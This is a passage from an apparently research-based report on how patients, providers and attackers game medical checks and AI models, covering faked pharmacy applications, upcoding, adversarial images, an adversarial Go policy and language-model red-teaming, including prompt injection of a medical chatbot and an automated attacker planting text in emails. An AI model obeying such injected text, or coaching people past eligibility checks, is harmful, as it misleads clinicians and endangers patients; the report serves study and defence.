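ImPACT has built-in flags for suspicious results, and estimates of the share of sandbaggers they catch range from 50% to 89%. The highest figure comes from a study cited in the test's manual. In the 2013 experiment *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT*, the flags caught 60% of uncoached volunteers and 75% of coached ones, so the coaching apparently didn't help. Gaudet and Weyandt (2017), in *Immediate Post-Concussion and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)*, reviewed four studies of the flags and found a rate of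 roughly 80%. Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, ran a randomised trial in which the flags missed half. Butler University, where Raab and Peak did the work, reports that the flags missed 20 of 40 sandbaggers and raised no false alarms among 37 people who tried their best. According to the abstract *Can You Outsmart the ImPACT Test?*, those who escaped detection were more often taking the test for the first time, so practice doesn't explain their success.

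Stricter flags exist, but they also catch honest people. In the 2013 experiment, additional indicators raised detection to 95% of the uncoached volunteers and 100% of the coached ones. The experiment's indicators also flagged 47.6% of 7,897 young athletes at a hospital in the American Midwest, and it is hard to believe that nearly half were cheating.

Honest athletes with certain conditions are especially likely to fail. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders* examined the results of 33,772 high school athletes. The standard flags rejected 7.1% of them overall. Among those with a neurodevelopmental disorder or a history of special education, the rate ranged from 9.7% to 54.3%, depending on the criteria.

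Doctors have kept using the test anyway. Peak, whose trial was the most damaging to it, wanted to improve its flags rather than scrap it. Supporters of this view would say the same about a medical AI that half of determined liars can fool, as long as someone also examines the athlete after the injury.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

The most famous evidence that doctors are easy to fool is doubtful. In 1973, the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *Science* that eight healthy people had gone to 12 mental hospitals. They said they heard voices saying "hollow", "empty" and "thud", and otherwise behaved normally. Rosenhan wrote that the hospitals promptly admitted all of them and diagnosed all but one with schizophrenia.

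Psychiatrists objected at once. Ruscio (2015), in *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study*, traces the criticism from letters to *Science* in April 1973 to a long critique by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer in 1976. One complaint was that Rosenhan had picked anecdotes from a large body of observations instead of making proper comparisons. Seymour Kety, another psychiatrist, argued that if he drank a quart of blood and vomited it in an emergency room, the staff would treat him for a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that doctors can't diagnose ulcers. The doctors in his example reason correctly from false evidence, as a perfect model would.

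Critics later doubted that the study happened as Rosenhan described it. The journalist Susannah Cahalan spent years looking for the eight pseudopatients and could identify only two, one of them Rosenhan. The hospital record of at least one pseudopatient lists much more than three odd words, including sleeplessness and suicidal thoughts, which would have made admission sensible. Scull (2020), in *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades*, calls the study one of the greatest scientific frauds of recent history. The study can't be used to estimate how often psychiatrists believe patients who lie.

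Rosenhan also reported a sequel, in which a hospital agreed to watch for impostors for three months. Its staff judged 41 of 193 patients to be fakes, although Rosenhan had sent nobody. This would show how suspicion harms honest patients, but it too rests on Rosenhan's word.

In *Rosenhan revisited* (2023), Scull argues that the study nevertheless played a crucial role in persuading American psychiatrists to rewrite their diagnostic manual. The new edition, published in 1980, explicitly listed the symptoms of each disorder. Such lists make diagnoses more consistent, but anyone can read them. The symptom-coached students in Bensink's experiment prepared with criteria of this kind.

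### The case for waiting

If medicine can absorb some deception, regulators don't have to solve the problem before they allow AI into clinics. In their *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues consider a version of this argument based on what they call the "procrastination principle" of the early internet. The internet's designers kept the network simple and flexible by deliberately leaving many problems for users at its edges to solve when they arose.

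Applied to medical AI, the principle is a reason not to make rules early. They write that acting early would at best produce more resilient systems, but at worst would tie medicine to a wrong idea of who the attackers are and to regulations that make it harder to respond to the real ones. Holding back every vulnerable algorithm until it was secure might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could help millions of people and adequate security was not close. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the co-authors, gave blunter advice to "release and iterate as we learn" in the Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks*, which gives the example of rural patients who have no specialist nearby.

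Events since 2019 partly support this. Rules written that year might well have focused on invisible changes to medical images and would have done little about patients who argue with a chatbot. But the comparison with the internet is imperfect, because internet users who solved a problem at their own end were usually protecting themselves, whereas some users of medical AI are the ones gaming it.

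Finlayson and colleagues suggested that, in the meantime, hospitals compute a "fingerprint" of each image when they take it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could compare it with the fingerprint of the image that reached the algorithm. This would expose an image altered after capture, but not a genuine photograph of the wrong person's mole.

### When gaming helps patients

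Tom Slee, a writer on technology, objected to both the waiting and the fingerprints. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) begins by observing that people who work with automated systems learn to correct for the systems' mistakes. A *workaround* is a change to the input that makes the system give the right answer when it would otherwise give the wrong one. Slee's main example comes from the legal scholar Jennifer Raso, who studied welfare offices in Ontario after a computer took over decisions about benefits. Caseworkers learned to enter their clients' details in ways that produced the decision they believed the law and the client's needs required.

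The weight-loss service could easily create a need for this. Suppose an applicant who is 1.70 metres tall has lost a whole leg and weighs 75 kilograms. Her body mass index is 26, so the model refuses her. A whole leg is roughly a sixth of a person's weight, so without the amputation she would weigh about 90 kilograms and have an index of 31. If the form has no box for amputations and she enters 90, she gives false information but arguably gets the right decision.

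In a laboratory, researchers know the correct answer and can tell such a correction from an attack. Slee argues that in practice often nobody knows the correct answer for an individual patient. The two then look identical, so a defence that blocks one will block the other. Slee thinks that fingerprinting images would reduce doctors to supervised data entry clerks and leave them less able to resist an insurer that sets its algorithm to save money. Insurers can game the system too. Slee quotes an article on doctors' billing that reports a suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse claims they would approve on appeal, knowing that many people won't have time to appeal.

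Slee criticizes waiting on financial grounds. If a hospital buys an AI before anyone has worked out what it costs to supervise, the AI looks cheaper than the doctor it replaces, and the hospital discovers the remaining costs later. Finlayson and colleagues had asked about procrastination without recommending it, but Slee's criticism applies to anyone who does recommend it.

Some workarounds can still do harm. When a sympathetic doctor embellishes a record to get a patient a drug, the insurer's rule may have been right for that patient. Slee's argument is strongest when a professional who has examined the patient makes the change, and weaker when the patient makes it alone.

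### One doctor's weakness and one model's

The most serious objection to this view is scale. Medicine learned to live with deception when each doctor judged patients for herself. A story that fools one doctor may fail with the next, who asks different questions or has had a bad experience with that drug. Copies of a model don't differ in this way, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them until the developer fixes the weakness. Different products with the same basic design may share it too, as *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease models, warns.

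Suppose any given story fools one doctor in 20, and one story in 20 fools the model. As long as patients make up their own stories, the doctors and the model are equally easy to fool. Then somebody posts a story that fooled the model, and 50 people a day start using it. The story still fools only one doctor in 20, so the doctors give two or three wrong approvals a day, while the model is fooled nearly every time and gives about 50.

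Defenders of the clinical view reply that a central fix spreads just as fast. Nobody can update 1,000 doctors overnight, and many would keep believing the story for years. In the example, the doctors would make about 900 wrong approvals over a year. The model would reach that number in 18 days, so it would make fewer wrong approvals over the year only if its developer stopped the trick sooner than that and users didn't soon find a replacement.

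Eighteen days may be optimistic, because the developer has to notice the trick first, and patients who got what they wanted don't complain. Hospitals are also slow to update their software, though a company that runs its own chatbot can presumably move faster. ImPACT's history isn't encouraging either. It is a single product with one set of flags, so its publisher could in principle improve them for every school at once. Yet six years after an experiment showed how to catch nearly all sandbaggers, the built-in flags missed half of those in the trial by Raab and colleagues.

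The publisher may have had a good reason to leave out the stricter flags, given how many honest athletes they reject. An overcautious update to a widely used model would also spread as fast as a good one, turning away honest patients everywhere on the same day. By contrast, when one doctor becomes too suspicious after a patient fools her, her other patients can go elsewhere.

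## Do patients adapt to deployed systems?

People in all four camps expect some patients to learn what a system accepts and to change what they submit. Laboratory attacks can't show how many patients do this, or how. The fullest record from ordinary life comes from British online pharmacies, which are real versions of the weight-loss service. They sell Wegovy and Mounjaro, injected drugs that make people feel full sooner. An adult normally qualifies with a body mass index (BMI) of 30, or 27 with a related condition such as high blood pressure. Most users buy the drugs privately.

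### From false numbers to edited photographs

At first, patients could deceive online pharmacies by entering a false number in a form. In January 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies*, BBC journalists bought prescription medicines, including weight-loss drugs, from 20 online pharmacies that did not check properly. The consumer organisation Which? tested several pharmacies the same year and reported in *The truth about weight loss jabs* that it could "self-declare anything we liked".

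BBC's *'Skinny jabs' too easy to order online, GP warns* quotes a 32-year-old woman who wanted to lose a stone (about 6 kilograms) after giving birth. "I did lie about my weight just to meet the threshold," she said. The pharmacy asked for two pictures, and the drug arrived within 24 hours. She didn't mention altering the pictures. If she was only a few kilograms below the threshold, the pictures would barely have shown the difference.

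In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, told online pharmacies to stop relying on questionnaires alone. Prescribers had to check a patient's weight, height or BMI independently, for instance on a video call, in person or through the patient's GP. The following month, GPhC inspectors objected to a pharmacy's practice of verifying weight from videos that patients uploaded. The pharmacy replied that patients recorded these videos while filling in the form.

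People continued to get around the checks. In June 2025 the BBC reported that it had bought drugs from two pharmacies, MedExpress and Juniper, by giving a false weight and supplying photographs. Later that year, Stevanovic's *People fake weight to obtain 'skinny jabs', says GP* quoted an Essex doctor who said people were hiding heavy objects on their bodies to raise the reading on the scales. Software that looks for signs of editing would not detect this, because the photograph of the reading is genuine.

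Pharmacy Business' *12 pharmacies penalised for selling weight loss medicines without patient verification* reported that the GPhC had meanwhile taken action against at least 12 pharmacies for supplying weight-loss drugs without appropriate checks, and against nine others that had relied too heavily on questionnaires when selling medicines online.

In January 2026 an ITV News reporter showed that photographs were a weak check too. She used basic software to make herself look heavier in her pictures, and three companies approved her for weight-loss jabs within a week, according to STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*. The first package came two days after she applied. Three other women told her they had got the drug the same way, and one said that taking, editing and uploading the picture took five minutes. Other pharmacies prevented this by requiring a live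 video call or another real-time check. ITV did not report whether a person or a program had reviewed the pictures that got through.

The GPhC told ITV that one photograph was not enough on its own, and that it had already taken action against about 18 pharmacies with inadequate online checks. It then inspected all three companies that had supplied the reporter. Two were not meeting all its standards and the third was still under investigation, according to Pharmacy Business' *Doctored photos used to get skinny jabs online*.

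A month later the BBC did it again without editing anything. For *Online pharmacies rapped for selling weight-loss jabs without full checks*, its journalists overstated a buyer's weight by three stone (19 kilograms) and sent a four-year-old photograph. Voy and MedExpress both accepted the application, and the drugs arrived the next day.

MedExpress had also supplied the BBC in 2025. It said it had been working with the GPhC on stronger safeguards since April of that year and would have them in place by April 2026. It was therefore still accepting false weights about ten months after it started work on the problem, compared with the 18 days that the developer had in the earlier comparison with doctors.

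### Who was fooled

Which? repeated its undercover test in 2026 and found that pharmacies had become much stricter about weight. Its tester therefore gave a true weight, in the overweight range, but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure, which lowers the BMI needed to qualify, and gave a fake address for the GP. Four of ten pharmacies sent the drug. Four others refused a consultation without genuine GP details, and two asked for proof of the condition.

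The false blood pressure claim may have made no difference at two of those four companies. Voy told Which? that it prescribes to anyone with a BMI of 25 or more, with or without a related condition, and MedExpress says on its website that it sometimes does the same. Doctors and pharmacists may legally prescribe a drug outside its licence when they judge it appropriate.

The companies' replies give some idea of who or what accepted the false information.

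| Test | What was false or misleading | Who sent the drug | Who checked, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Weight | Juniper, MedExpress | Juniper said prescribers assess every patient, but that this case departed from its protocols |
| January 2026 | Edited photographs | Three companies | Not reported |
| February 2026 | Weight and an old photograph | Voy, MedExpress | Voy said UK-registered clinicians; MedExpress said it screens all photographs, but not how |
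| 2026 | High blood pressure and GP's address | Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy, Zava | Superdrug said a clinician decided; Zava said it relies on patients' honesty |

The companies that answered clearly said that human clinicians make the decision. Their regulator expects a qualified person to make it, so they had a reason to say this, and a clinician who approves hundreds of forms a day may add little to what the form does. Still, these tests show that people got false evidence past forms, and apparently past the professionals who read them, but not that anyone fooled a trained model.

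A better model might have caught some of the edited pictures, but it could not have caught a false claim of high blood pressure from someone who sent no evidence. The old photograph is between these two cases, because the picture may contain nothing false.

### How common it is

An undercover test shows that a lie can work but not how many patients tell it. Journalists apply because they intend to lie, and they may choose pharmacies they have heard are lax. ITV did not say how many companies turned its reporter down. The February BBC report cites an estimate that 1.6 million adults in Britain had used the drugs in the past year. The tests would probably have come out the same whether 1% of those adults (16,000 people) or 20% (320,000) had lied to get the drug.

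People who handle real applications and patients say faking is common, but they haven't counted cases. In April 2026, the superintendent pharmacist of Quick Meds, an online pharmacy that specialises in these drugs, described the problem in *Ensuring patient safety*, a letter in The Pharmaceutical Journal. He reported a significant rise over six months in patients altering their photographs with AI tools, often subtly, and said some images were entirely AI-generated. He wrote that human reviewers can catch altered pictures by inspecting them carefully, and he listed signs to look for.

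The letter is useful because it concerns patients rather than journalists. But it describes one pharmacy, gives no figures and can include only the alterations that staff noticed. A rise could also come from staff getting better at spotting them. The journal's later article on online pharmacies repeats the point in almost the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence.

The GPhC has the largest set of records. *Weight management medicines and services* (2026), which it published in April, covers 77 inspection reports and 1,307 complaints and other concerns from 2024 and 2025. About 11% of the concerns were about BMI checks, and members of the public sent in 72% of those. Some objected that buyers could simply declare their own BMI or support it with easily manipulated photographs. Healthcare professionals reported pharmacies that did not verify weight at all.

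These numbers can't measure lying either. The total rose from 208 concerns in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, but many of the new ones were about deliveries, refunds and prices. Concerns about BMI checks increased from February 2025, just as the public was learning from the new guidance what checks to expect. The GPhC also analysed the concerns as first reported, without looking at what investigators later found, and patients who lied successfully had no reason to contact the regulator.

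The review contains some evidence of how buyers learn what to say. One questionnaire listed the medicines that would disqualify an applicant, which made it easier to give false answers. There were also reports that pharmacies had visited online weight-loss forums to point out ways round eligibility checks, or to promote sellers that lacked proper checks. If those reports are right, some of the coaching came from the businesses that were supposed to do the checking. Pharmacies earn money from each approval, and a better model would not help much if the pharmacy using it wanted to approve ineligible buyers.

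It is also hard to prove that patients were responding to the rules. The order of events fits that explanation, since reports of edited photographs followed once pharmacies that had accepted a typed number began to demand photographs. A consultant at the Priory, a private mental health provider, told ITV in January 2026 that her colleagues had not come across the practice six months earlier. But image-editing tools improved and demand for the drugs grew over the same period, so faked pictures would probably have increased even if the rules had stayed the same. Which? itself chose the blood pressure lie, so the lie reveals a gap that patients could use but doesn't show that they have started using it.

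Some patients do adapt. Several have said so, and one pharmacy sees enough edited pictures to warn others. The share of patients who do this is unknown. In October 2026 a committee of MPs noted that providers still depend on patients to confirm information about themselves (Marshall, 2026, *Give private providers secure access to patient records for weight-loss jabs*).

### Symptom checkers and online triage

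Writers on medical AI sometimes mention a British trial in which patients planned to trick a chatbot into giving them a doctor's appointment. In the version given by Humanitas University's *5 reasons why Artificial Intelligence won't replace physicians*, participants in a National Health Service (NHS) chatbot experiment suggested that they would use the system to see a doctor sooner instead of following its advice.

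In September 2017, local NHS bodies in north-west London held six focus groups on a symptom checker they were considering from Babylon, whose app asked patients about their illness and could book them a video consultation. The groups commented that there was "a risk of some people gaming the symptom checker", according to Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients 'gaming' system*. The NHS bodies concluded that the app was unlikely to reduce demand for appointments and cancelled the pilot before it began. The Independent reported that an earlier version of the board's paper had said the scheme went to a full test, which may be how the story that a trial took place started.

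In this case, people in a discussion predicted that others might fool a model, a form or a doctor, though nobody did. The prediction could well have been right, but the system never opened, so it is very weak evidence of what patients do.

The NHS ran trials of online triage that year in four areas of England, as part of its 111 service for urgent medical advice. One of them used Babylon's software. NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) covers 8,671 completed assessments. About 40% of online users were directed to primary care (mainly GPs, dentists and pharmacists), compared with 60% of callers. The shares sent to emergency care were similar, at up to 20% online and 21% by phone. If many online users had exaggerated to get a GP appointment, one might expect a higher share of them than of callers to be sent to primary care.

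This is only mildly reassuring. Online users were mostly between 18 and 35 and had less urgent needs, so the comparison could hide some exaggeration. In two areas the service asked users what they would do next, and people it had told to go to an emergency department often said they would see a GP instead. NHS England suggested that these users had answered some questions inaccurately and then corrected for the mistake themselves. But someone who had exaggerated in the hope of seeing a GP, and was told to go to an emergency department instead, would have given the same reply.

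Better evidence comes from patients who use online forms to contact their GP practice. In *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, a 2026 interview study, some patients described choosing words or phrases to make the practice treat their request as more urgent. One said she had to "bend it" to make the system work. Practitioners also noticed that patients sometimes exaggerated. These patients were mainly trying to influence the staff who read the forms, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether a model would respond the same way.

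The practice may not have been wrong to see them sooner. Most practitioners in the study worried about the opposite mistake, in which a patient writes too little on the form and staff underestimate the risk. A patient who has learned to describe her distress in words that get attention may simply have corrected for a bad form, much like the Ontario caseworkers Slee described. A developer who labelled all such messages as manipulation would teach a model to ignore some people who need help.

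In *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, a South African study of in-person triage, some patients had worked out which complaints would move them from the green category to the more urgent yellow or orange. The doctor would realise during the consultation that the complaint did not fit, but by then it was usually easier to treat the patient than to argue about the category. Patients could game an AI in the same way if it only flagged suspicious answers and nobody had the time or the wish to act on the flags.

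### Upcoding, where the numbers are better

The best-measured response to a health-care formula comes from hospitals, nursing homes and insurers. Many of them receive more money for sicker patients and also record how sick those patients are. Economists have studied the resulting upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than they are, for nearly 40 years in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

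Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a RAND Corporation definition that compares the complexity a provider records with what the provider would record "if payment were unrelated to complexity". To make this comparison, researchers look for times when a payment rule changed, or for organisations that face the same rule with different motives.

In 2019, Medicare began to pay skilled nursing facilities according to how clinically complex their patients were. Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2024), in *Too Sick to be True?*, set out to measure the effect on 5.43 million episodes in which a patient went from hospital to one of these facilities between 2018 and 2021. The later article of the same name found that facilities recorded more complexity after the change, especially for-profit facilities. Some of the increase may have been honest, since a nursing home that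 had never been paid for recording a patient's anaemia may have started to record it.

Hospitals appear to change their coding substantially in response to payment rules. American hospitals often receive a fixed sum for each type of case, with higher sums for more severe versions. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a review, describes a study of about 37.9 million hospital stays in five states. The study's researchers attributed up to two-thirds of the growth in the most severe category to changes in coding rather than sicker patients, and estimated the extra payments at $14.6 billion in 2019. The review warns against applying this figure elsewhere, and distinguishes deliberate upcoding from "DRG creep", a drift towards more severe codes that may be partly unintentional.

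Estimates of upcoding across Medicare vary widely, partly because researchers use different methods (Joiner, Lin and Pantano, 2024, *Upcoding in medicare*). But several kinds of evidence point in the same direction, and nobody has shown the same for weight-loss applicants.

The organisations usually game a published formula. A private insurer in Medicare reports each member's diagnoses to the government, which uses them to calculate the insurer's payment. The model for this calculation is public, so the insurer can find out which diagnoses raise its payment without probing the model. A human auditor may examine the records later, but audits cover only some cases and often miss fraud.

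### Finding the worst offenders without knowing the truth

An auditor who wants to catch upcoding faces a more extreme form of the labelling problem described earlier, because nobody has a list of false diagnoses. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to rank insurers, without such a list, by their willingness to game.

They start from the same reasoning as strategic classification. Let d* be the true share of an insurer's members who have some condition, and d the share that the insurer reports. The insurer picks the d that maximises

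R(d) − λ c(d − d*)

R is the payment, c is the burden of exaggerating (such as having to produce supporting records), and λ measures how reluctant this insurer is to game the system.

The auditor sees the reported rate d but not the true rate d*, so λ can't be worked out. A high reported rate may come from an insurer that exaggerates or from one with sick members. A simple comparison can therefore fail badly. In one of the paper's examples, R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, so an insurer's best strategy is to add 1/(2λ) to its true rate.

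| | Insurer A (λ = 10) | Insurer B (λ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate among its own members | 5% | 12% |
| Rate it reports | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for A's members | 10% | 6.7% |

An auditor who went by reported rates would investigate B, although A exaggerates three times as much. The bottom row gives the right answer because it compares the two insurers on the same people. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues prove that this comparison always ranks insurers correctly under their assumptions. In practice nobody observes the bottom row, so the researchers estimate it. They fit a statistical model of how each insurer codes members with given characteristics, then use it to predict how B would have coded A's members.

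In tests on synthetic data, where the researchers knew who was gaming, the method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than alternatives such as picking insurers at random, picking those with the highest payments, or looking for unusual records. Looking for unusual records works badly when gaming is common, because the false records then look normal. On real Medicare claims, the ranking correlated with the number of for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since nobody confirmed that the top-ranked insurers had cheated.

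The method also requires enough data about the members. If A's members are sicker in some way that the data don't record, the model will count their illness as gaming. The method also assumes that the characteristics used for the comparison are true, so an insurer that could falsify those too would be harder to catch.

The technique has a more basic limit when applied to patients. It can compare an insurer with its rivals because an insurer makes thousands of coding decisions, but someone who applies twice for a weight-loss drug leaves almost nothing to compare. It might work better for a regulator trying to find online pharmacies that approve the kinds of applicants others would refuse. That may also be more useful than looking for individual patients who game the system, given reports that pharmacies advertise ways around the checks.

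### The route people take

The documented cases nearly all involve false evidence or selective wording. Applicants typed a false weight, edited a picture or put something heavy under their clothes. Patients chose phrases that would get a GP's attention, and hospitals and insurers recorded more severe diagnoses. None of this required knowing how a model works internally. Most of it would have worked on a human who saw the same information, and some of it apparently did.

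None of these sources describes a patient who used a computed, invisible change to an image. The closest cases are the edited photographs, but those worked by making the person look heavier to anyone who saw them. The documented use of AI in these cases was to help applicants produce the pictures. Invisible changes would be hard to detect, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody has tried them. But patients have had little reason to try them while they can get the drug with a five-minute photo edit.

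The records also contain no patient who obtained a drug or an appointment through prompt injection. This absence is less informative, because the pharmacies in these tests asked for forms and photographs, and a form with a fixed threshold has no instructions to override. The researchers who tested Doctronic's chatbot needed only conversation to override its instructions. As more services let a language model read what patients write, people who now look for the right words for a GP's form will be able to do the same with the model.

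## Does training on past attacks stop new ones?

Supporters of better training data and security researchers disagree about whether a model trained on past attacks will resist new ones. Researchers have tested this with image classifiers, Go programs and language models by training a system on attacks and then letting someone attack the finished version. Few of the tests involved medicine, and none involved patients.

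### Image classifiers

The longest record of results comes from the CIFAR10 photographs. The usual rules let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and the attack program calculates these changes on the finished model. Ordinary classifiers usually get almost none of the attacked pictures right. In 2018, the adversarially trained model that Schmidt and colleagues tested got 47% right. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 models trained to resist attacks under the same rules, and the best gets 75.3% right.

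Training on attacks protects against new attacks of the same kind. But progress has been slow, and even the best model is wrong about one attacked picture in four. The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

Developers have also tended to overrate their own defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein combined four attack methods into one standard test and tried it on more than 50 defended models. In most cases the published accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too high. Bunzel's figures come from this test, so they should be more reliable than the older claims.

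The protection is much weaker against changes that the training did not include. The digit classifier that withstood every small change failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Zimmerli and colleagues cite similar results for photographs. Shifting or rotating a picture can mislead leading classifiers, and changing its hue and saturation but not its brightness has lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 to below 10%. Anyone with a phone can make these changes to a photograph of a mole, whereas calculating thousands of tiny changes takes special software.

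### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explained why a model trained to resist attacks may do worse on honest cases. Suppose the outline of a mole points to the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The photograph also contains thousands of faint colour patterns, each nearly useless alone, which together give the right answer 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every colour value slightly can reverse all the faint patterns but can't redraw the outline. A model that relies on the outline is still right 95% of the time under attack, but on honest cases it is less accurate than a model that relies on the patterns.

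In their mathematical version, one strong feature is correct with probability p, and the attacker can reverse all the weak ones. If a classifier makes a share δ of errors on honest cases, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on honest cases can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data can't raise this limit, because the attacker can turn the extra evidence against the model. But the example is artificial and doesn't show how much the two kinds of accuracy conflict in real pictures.

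Bunzel measured it by comparing hardened classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for three collections of photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000, but in the ImageNet tests the attacker could change each picture only half as much. The last column applies the earlier formula for deciding when a defence is worthwhile, assuming that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong.

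| | Hardened models, honest pictures | Hardened models, attacked pictures | Accuracy lost on honest pictures | Share of attacks above which hardening pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 35% |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 15% |

These losses depend on how closely Bunzel could match the designs of the hardened and ordinary models. For about half of the models, he had to use the accuracy of a related design, and excluding those models reduces the loss on CIFAR-100 to 14 points. Only two hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. The best models do better than the averages. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

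If the mole clinic faced similar losses, at least one in eight of its photographs would have to be attacked before this kind of hardening reduced its total errors. There is no documented case of a patient sending a calculated alteration to a medical service. For now, the clinic would probably misdiagnose more people with the hardened model than with the original.

### Scans and slides

Medical images also contain the faint patterns that Tsipras and colleagues described. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested models on five standard collections against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 4. Models that relied on the faint patterns scored 0% on every collection. Adversarially trained models kept most of their accuracy, as the next table shows. Each score is the average of the accuracies for each category, so common diagnoses don't count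 more than rare ones.

| Adversarially trained model for | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

This greatly benefits anyone who faces such attacks. But a model that misreads about a quarter of unaltered pathology slides would be of little use in a hospital, even if nobody attacked it.

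Adversarial training does not noticeably reduce every medical model's performance. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) reports that it usually lowers performance on clean images. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant loss in a model that judges the quality of CT scans, and the model still agreed closely with human observers after the training. That model has a narrower task than a diagnostic classifier. It helps a hospital choose scanner settings by checking how easily a viewer could locate something in the image, so it may rely less on faint patterns.

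Training on attacked medical images can also introduce wrong labels. Pal and colleagues added their redrawn chest X-rays to the training data and gave each the label of the original. Those labels are correct only if the redrawing didn't change the visible disease, and it may have done so in about a quarter of their multi-disease images. A model trained on those images could learn to report diseases that are no longer visible.

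### A long contest in Go

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones and capture groups by surrounding them. A model that plays Go should be easy to defend, because the best programs play far better than any human, an opponent can make only legal moves, and both sides see the whole board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their program won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the ring could no longer be saved. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the tactic and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

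KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions of this kind to the training games. Conditions for fixing the problem with better data were close to ideal, because the attack was consistent, amateurs could easily learn to avoid it, and the developer could produce as many examples as he wanted, with no uncertainty about who had won.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers, which could try moves against the defended program but couldn't see its internal numbers.

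A Go program plays better when it examines more possible positions before each move, so the results depend on how many the defender examines. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines only 64.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on example positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, against another attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
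| KataGo, May 2024, with more examples added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same version, against another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The training worked against the attacks it included. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker after learning from the example positions, and after nine rounds it lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But most of the new attackers won with slightly different rings. People could hardly tell these variations apart and found them no harder to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned particular shapes instead of the general danger. The attacker that won 91% of games used an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

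The attacker that won 91% of games also needed only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5%. However, in the nine rounds Tseng and colleagues ran, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully secure if developers could generate enough varied attacks. Even the defences they tested made attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. There seems to have been no published rematch since 2024, so we don't know how today's programs would do.

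The Go contest tests whether a model that has seen many examples of a trick will recognise the next version. It doesn't directly test any of a patient's three routes, because Go players don't submit false information. By 2024, the security researchers had proved mostly right, even though the examples were perfectly labelled.

### Language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that attackers who adapt to a defence could defeat most published defences for language models. Developers have since tried roughly what Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go, with a much larger supply of attacks.

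OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. It trained against a varied group of defender models, which learned at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defender misbehave, for example through text planted in an email or web page. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still completing the task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, the attacker needed stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker to train GPT-5.6's predecessors.

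In a test on GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios that had not been part of its training, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version of the attacker discovered one type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

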